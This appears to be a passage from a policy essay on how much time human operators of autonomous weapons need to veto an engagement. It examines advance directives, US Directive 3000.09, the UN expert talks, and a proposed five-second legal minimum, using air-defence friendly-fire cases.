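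A person's intervention can also disrupt the learned software that some drones use to navigate. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) reports that a temporary override can degrade the memory such software uses to make later decisions. Erasing the memory, or hiding what happened during the override, did not consistently help. Software that received information about the override performed better once it was back in control. Systems that follow fixed rules do not have this problem, but designers who put learned software of this kind into weapons will have to test the return of control as well as the takeover.

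### Limits in advance or a route back in

If operators often cannot intervene well in time, people could make more of the decisions before the fight starts. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes "advance control directives" for periods when nobody can step in. She models them on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. A military directive would describe the weapon, the surroundings in which it may operate, the missions it may carry out and who is responsible for each function. It would also record the commander's goals and how much risk the commander accepts.

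Commanders would prepare a directive with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, using simulations. In these, they could slow down a fast engagement and examine each of the machine's decisions, which no operator can do in ten seconds. Devitt argues that a commander who had received only some of the relevant facts could not take full moral responsibility for the result.

Devitt acknowledges a serious weakness in her model. Medical directives have often failed to achieve their intended outcomes, because illness takes unexpected turns and patients cannot discuss every possibility beforehand. She replies that a machine is easier to limit than an illness, because designers can restrict it to a few functions and it will not change its mind about the agreement. Even with those limits, the enemy can still do something that nobody simulated.

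A directive can tell a weapon what to do in a situation outside the plan, but only if the weapon can detect that it is in one. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were also limits that people had set in advance, and the Tornado that was shot down met them, so the system did not flag the case as unusual. Limits on place and time are more robust against this kind of error. A ban on automatic fire along the route into Ali Al Salem might have protected the aircraft however Patriot classified it, though an enemy who learned of the ban could have sent missiles along the same route.

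In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor, and Carolyn Sharp, then a law student, assume that armed forces will eventually use fully autonomous weapons, and argue that commanders must still be able to override them. Their main example is a Soviet officer who declined to report an apparent nuclear attack although his computer rated the warning as highly reliable. The warning was false, and he had drawn on knowledge from outside the system that the computer had not been programmed to consider.

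The example supports having a person available for events the designers did not foresee. It gives weaker support to emergency intervention in air defence, because the officer had minutes to think and was deciding what to report. Jensen and Sharp recognise that people may defer to a machine that is usually right, and they want armed forces to encourage overrides when circumstances justify them. But a person who has a way to intervene may still lack the time or situation awareness to use it.

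Jensen and Sharp would also hold people responsible for an unjustified override that makes things worse. This could discourage careless interference, but also the interventions they want. An operator with ten seconds to act cannot know whether an inquiry will later find an override justified, and may feel safer leaving the decision to the machine. Jensen and Sharp say no one should be blamed for a reasonable intervention that turns out badly. Operators would have to trust that investigators will judge them by what they could have known at the time.

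McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, takes a position between these two. He treats intervention as risk management, in which people watch for and respond to developments that make an unlawful attack unacceptably likely. To do this, they need enough information and enough influence over the weapon. He doesn't require constant manual control, and points out that armed forces already use missiles they cannot guide after launch. But he counts a runaway failure that nobody can stop among the risks of autonomous weapons.

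Under McFarland's approach, limits set in advance can provide most of the control when intervention is slow, and a person handles what the limits miss. Commanders must still judge how much risk is acceptable and how likely an operator is to succeed in intervening. For a missile that allows ten seconds to intervene, they would need to know how often crews stop a wrong shot in that time, which no public trial has measured. If a drone has no radio link, the preset limits are the only control.

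## Should the rules guarantee the operator a minimum time?

Neither American policy nor the law of war guarantees a weapon's operator a set number of seconds to step in. Both call for judgement or precautions in general terms and leave armed forces to decide how much time these take. Some critics want the rules to guarantee a minimum time, and one has proposed five seconds.

### What the rules require now

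US Department of Defense policy, set out in Directive 3000.09 and last revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that this was still the policy in July 2026, though the phrase lacked a clear definition. An operator who approves each shot could meet the standard, and so could a commander who sets criteria in advance and lets the software fire.

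The directive comes closest to mentioning the operator's time when it defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". On a strict reading, a weapon would not meet this definition if its operators' veto always came too late. But the directive also exempts some supervised weapons from its review by senior officials, including the ones that give operators the least time: those that defend bases and crewed ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks".

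In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require weapons to have a way for people to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and enough data for the people monitoring them. The Arms Control Association reports no minimum time in the draft. A missile battery with a working stop button could therefore comply even if its crew could never press it in time.

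The main treaty rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. What is feasible depends partly on how much time there is, but the protocol sets no minimum. These rules protect civilians rather than an army's own aircrew, so they apply to the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down but not to the two jets that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003.

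### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. One draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for states to ensure that weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate self-destruct" or similar mechanisms.

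The word "timely" at least implies that a stop has to work soon enough to matter. But the "and/or" would let a state rely on self-destruction and give the operator no time. Under the draft, states should also limit how long a weapon may operate, but this wouldn't give the operator more time to think.

By the summer of 2026, the provision on control had become paragraph 36 of a draft report. Human Rights Watch (2026) listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon among the provision's main elements, but no time in which to do so. The experts adopted a final version of the report by consensus on 4 September. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a later meeting that the final version required control and human judgement and specified how people should exercise them, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).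 He did not mention a minimum time.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text dropped earlier language on predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Such requirements would have helped operators indirectly, because an operator who can predict a weapon's behaviour, or see the reason for a label, needs less time to assess either.

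| Text | Status | What it provides | Time for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Implied in one definition |
| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | Proposed | A method to intervene or end an attack | No minimum reported |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Superseded | "Timely" deactivation and/or self-destruction | Implied, with no minimum |
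| UN draft, summer 2026 | Superseded | Ability to deactivate or neutralise | None in Human Rights Watch's list |
| UN experts' report, September 2026 | Adopted, not binding | Control and human judgement | None in the chair's summary |

The final report covers any system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by its operator, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Because this definition depends on what a system can do, it seems to cover a Patriot battery even when the crew has chosen to approve every shot. A future rule on operators' minimum time could therefore apply to existing air defences as well as new weapons, unless states exclude the existing systems.

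States are not close to adopting such a rule. At the review conference in November 2026, they gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaign group's count of 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States preferred voluntary norms while Russia argued that existing law was enough.

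*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, it was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Russia had already told the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms of human control. If it keeps to that position, the experts cannot agree on a common minimum number of seconds for the operator.

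### How much time should an operator have?

Sharkey would go furthest, since he thinks proper control requires a person to know the situation around the target, take an active part in the decision and have "sufficient time for deliberation" on whether an attack is necessary and whom else it might harm. There must also be a way to suspend the attack quickly. He rejects giving the person only a limited time to veto an attack, because the attack goes ahead if the person has not finished thinking. Elsewhere, he has treated weapons that intercept incoming missiles and shells as a separate class, provided they work in uncluttered surroundings and someone can quickly shut them down.

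In 2019, the ICRC suggested a less demanding safeguard, in which a weapon would always alert its operator before an attack and leave enough time to intervene. Alerting the operator before every attack, rather than only when the software has low confidence, would also cover mistakes made with high confidence. But the crew in the warship example might need more time than the fast missile allows, and designers would have to decide whether the ship should then hold its fire.

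The ICRC has since focused more on what weapons may attack. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and would allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. It supports the draft requirement for human control but does not propose a minimum time. Restricting targets would protect civilians even when nobody can intervene. It would protect them less when software mistakes an airliner for a missile, since a missile would be a permitted target.

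Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), wants Congress to require a default minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as ships and vehicles. Commanders could waive it for operational need, and defences against incoming munitions would be exempt. The military services could require longer windows, for instance where many civilians were nearby.

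Other writers think the law does not require a decision at the last moment. The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in 2013 that an autonomous weapon can be lawful if the people who send it into battle have good reason to expect it to attack lawfully. Some governments take a similar view. According to an automatic United Nations transcript from 4 September 2026, Turkey said that the experts' text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

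This is probably right about existing law. Armies lawfully fire missiles that nobody can recall, and the duty to cancel an attack applies when a mistake "becomes apparent", but doesn't guarantee that anyone will be able to notice it. But a government can give its operators more time than the law requires, just as it can set stricter limits beforehand. The case for a minimum therefore depends on whether it would prevent enough mistakes to justify the delay.

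### Where the five seconds come from

Viteznik takes her lower limit from studies of drivers. She writes that people cannot build even minimal situation awareness in under about three seconds, that their understanding improves until about seven, and that extra time then helps less. Five seconds is in the middle of this range, so by her account the typical operator would still be learning useful things when the time ran out. The driving studies described earlier support five seconds even less, since some kinds of awareness took eight seconds or more.

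Her upper limit comes from research on combat identification, or telling friendly forces from enemies, in which people were less accurate when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. Viteznik treats this as evidence that waiting has drawbacks, but working from old information is different from taking time to think. On a display that runs ten seconds late, a jet flying at 250 metres per second appears 2.5 kilometres behind its true position. An operator who waits ten seconds while the display keeps updating has more information at the end than at the start. If the British inquiry was right about the Tornado, the Patriot software would have corrected its own label had the crew waited.

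Waiting is risky, mainly because the enemy may shoot or escape. The size of that risk depends on the particular fight, and the identification research doesn't measure it.

ARI's disputed figure of nine seconds for the Patriot crew does not support a five-second minimum either. Nine seconds is nearly twice the proposed minimum, and the crew still fired on a friendly aircraft. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute, which is 12 times the minimum. Viteznik concedes that the case doesn't prove five seconds would have saved the aircraft, and says only that a minimum could make a solution possible.

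### Who could use five seconds?

Nobody has published how long weapons crews take to assess a doubtful target, so any estimate of how many would finish in time depends on an assumption. The next table uses the same lognormal curve, with a log standard deviation of 0.5, and three possible medians. The middle column allows one second of the five for deciding and pressing a button.

| Median assessment time | Finish assessing within 5 s | Finish within 4 s, leaving 1 s to act | Window in which 95% finish assessing |
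|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 85% | 72% | 7 s |
| 6 s | 36% | 21% | 14 s |
| 10 s | 8% | 3% | 23 s |

A median of three seconds might be right for an operator who has followed the target throughout and needs to check one reading. Ten seconds is not especially pessimistic for an operator who is catching up, since people using the CHEX table took about that long for each change they had missed.

With a median of six seconds, more operators would finish in the second half of a ten-second window than in the first, so cutting the window to five seconds would remove the more useful half. A five-second window would still be better than none, because an operator cannot veto a shot that the software fires immediately.

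The minimum also works differently if the operator has to approve each shot. Viteznik's example is a naval officer who approves an attack on a fast boat after reading only the software's confidence score. A five-second rule would stop her from authorising the attack at once, but she could still decide in the first second and wait out the other four.

A delay may help more if it comes before the recommendation appears. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, people chose ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from an AI system. Some had to wait before seeing the advice, some had to make their own choice first, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than when they were simply shown the advice with an explanation. Choosing ingredients is very different from choosing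 targets, but the result suggests that operators would make better use of a pause if they had to examine the target before the software labelled it. Viteznik's five seconds start only after the operator has seen the recommendation.

A minimum for each target can also leave the operator very little time per target if the windows overlap. With a five-second minimum, if software recommends attacks on 15 vehicles in a convoy at once and all the windows run together, one operator has a third of a second for each vehicle. Running the windows one after another would take 75 seconds. The rule would have to specify whether windows may overlap, because developers who wanted speed would have every reason to run them together.

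### Would the minimum become the norm?

Viteznik describes five seconds as a minimum that each service could extend. Developers have to program some figure, though, and a legal minimum is easy to defend. Anyone who wants a longer window has to argue for it against colleagues who want the weapon to be faster. No armed force is known to have such a rule, so there is no direct evidence of how they would respond.

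UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping in cars, is a rough precedent for a binding minimum time. After signalling the driver to take over, a car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts a manoeuvre to stop safely, but it may start at once after a severe failure. The ten-second minimum is twice Viteznik's figure, even though taking over a car is an easier task.

More importantly, when the time runs out, the car slows down, which is usually the safer outcome, whereas a battery in automatic mode fires. A minimum time is much safer if the weapon holds fire when nobody responds, but then people at the airfield could die if the missile is real.

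### Exemptions that depend on the label

The exemption for incoming munitions is reasonable, because a five-second wait would make a tank's active protection system useless. But people applying the exemption have to know that the target is a munition, which is often what the crew or software has got wrong.

| Case | What those firing believed the target was | Would the five-second default apply? |
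|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | No |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | No |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | Cruise missile | No |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Anti-ship missiles | No |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Fighter aircraft | Possibly, but the captain had minutes |

The minimum would not have applied in any of the five cases. In the last three, as far as is publicly known, no machine recommended the shot, so the minimum period would never have begun. In the two Patriot cases, a false missile label would have exempted the engagement from the rule. The proposal is better suited to preventing staff from approving ground targets faster than they can examine them. It would do little to help the air-defence crews whose mistakes Viteznik uses to argue for it.

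Waivers have a similar weakness, because a commander is most likely to waive the rule when expecting a heavy attack, which is also when crews are most inclined to mistake other objects for missiles. In Kuwait in March 2003, for example, a commander would have had good reason to sign a waiver.

Rules could tie the exemption to the weapon instead of the label. Active protection systems and close-in guns would then be exempt, while longer-range batteries would have to give the operator whatever time was available. In the warship example, that would be up to 52 seconds against the slower missile. This is closer to the ICRC's idea of enough time, and it would often give the operator far more than five seconds. The software would still have to calculate the deadline, and a false track with a false speed would make that calculation wrong.

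### Would a pause help a faster enemy?

Viteznik accepts the main military objection, that American forces required to wait five seconds would be at a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that attack at machine speed. She replies that "physics, not doctrine" limits the time for intercepting a munition, whereas most other attacks can wait. She also points out that existing systems have delays, including slow data links and the few seconds in which Aegis and Patriot crews can intervene.

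Her reply holds for many attacks. A cruise missile flying 500 kilometres at 250 metres per second takes over half an hour to arrive, so five more seconds would add only 0.25 per cent to its flight time. The fast boat in her example would cover only about 100 metres in five seconds at 40 knots.

It holds less well in a duel. Two tanks that sight each other two kilometres apart can each fire a shell that reaches the other in little more than a second. A crew whose software had to wait five seconds could be killed before it was allowed to fire. The enemy tank is a platform rather than a munition, so the default would apply unless a commander had waived it. Physics limits such fights too. Viteznik does not count how many attacks on people and vehicles are like the tank duel and how many are like the cruise missile.

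Existing delays are also weak support for a guaranteed minimum time. A slow data link uses up time without helping anyone think, and armed forces are trying to remove such delays. An adversary that knew of a fixed five-second pause could also plan around it.

An international minimum would remove the disadvantage if every side kept to it, but inspectors could hardly check, because an army could change the delay in its software in minutes. The UN talks are unlikely to produce even a text before 2028, so any minimum in the next few years would be national. A government that adopted one would accept some extra risk to its own forces in return for fewer wrong attacks.

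### Who is answerable when the time was unusable?

An operator can have full authority to stop an attack but no realistic chance of doing so. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air-defence systems, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that automation has left operators with a role that is small yet impossibly complex. Operators are supposed to understand how the system chooses targets, know what is happening around them and question the machine's output, often in seconds. When they fail, investigators can easily blame the individual without examining the design of the job.

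Bode and Watts also argue that decades of such practice have shaped what governments regard as acceptable human control. States often cite air defences as proof that people can supervise autonomous weapons safely. If human control over air defences is already weak, the example lowers the standard for new weapons. Their argument is also a reason to worry about a five-second minimum, because a law would make a very short window officially adequate.

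The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The operator takes the blame for a failure and so protects the system's makers and owners, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Real cases vary more than this suggests. In 2023 an Iranian court sentenced the commander of the Tor that shot down flight PS752 to 13 years in prison and gave nine other people shorter terms. The United States disciplined nobody for the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. A state can therefore compensate people without settling which individual was at fault.

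The UN draft of December 2025 stated that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine and that states must ensure individual accountability. This rules out blaming the software but does not specify which person is accountable. It would be unfair to hold an operator accountable who had no usable time. The commander who selected automatic mode, the officials who accepted the weapon and the developers who set the operator's time window all had longer to consider the risk.

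A legal minimum could make this worse by protecting the people who chose the time window more than the operator who had to work within it. Suppose a crew has five seconds, fails to stop a wrong shot and faces an inquiry. The army can point out that the operator had the time the law requires, even if about four in five operators would have needed longer to assess the target and act, as with a median of six seconds.

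A fairer standard would compare the time an operator had with the time trained crews need in realistic trials. If only one crew in five could stop a wrong engagement in the time the operator had, the people who approved the weapon accepted that risk and should be held responsible for it. Commanders who signed a waiver reducing the operator's time would be responsible for that reduction.

Judging whether an operator could have acted differently depends on records that armed forces may not keep. The Senate draft would require weapons to store the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and would set up a collection of failures and near misses. In Viteznik's example, the system logs only that the officer approved the attack, which makes her look responsible. Investigators would also need to know when the recommendation appeared, what her screen showed and how long she had left to stop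 the attack.
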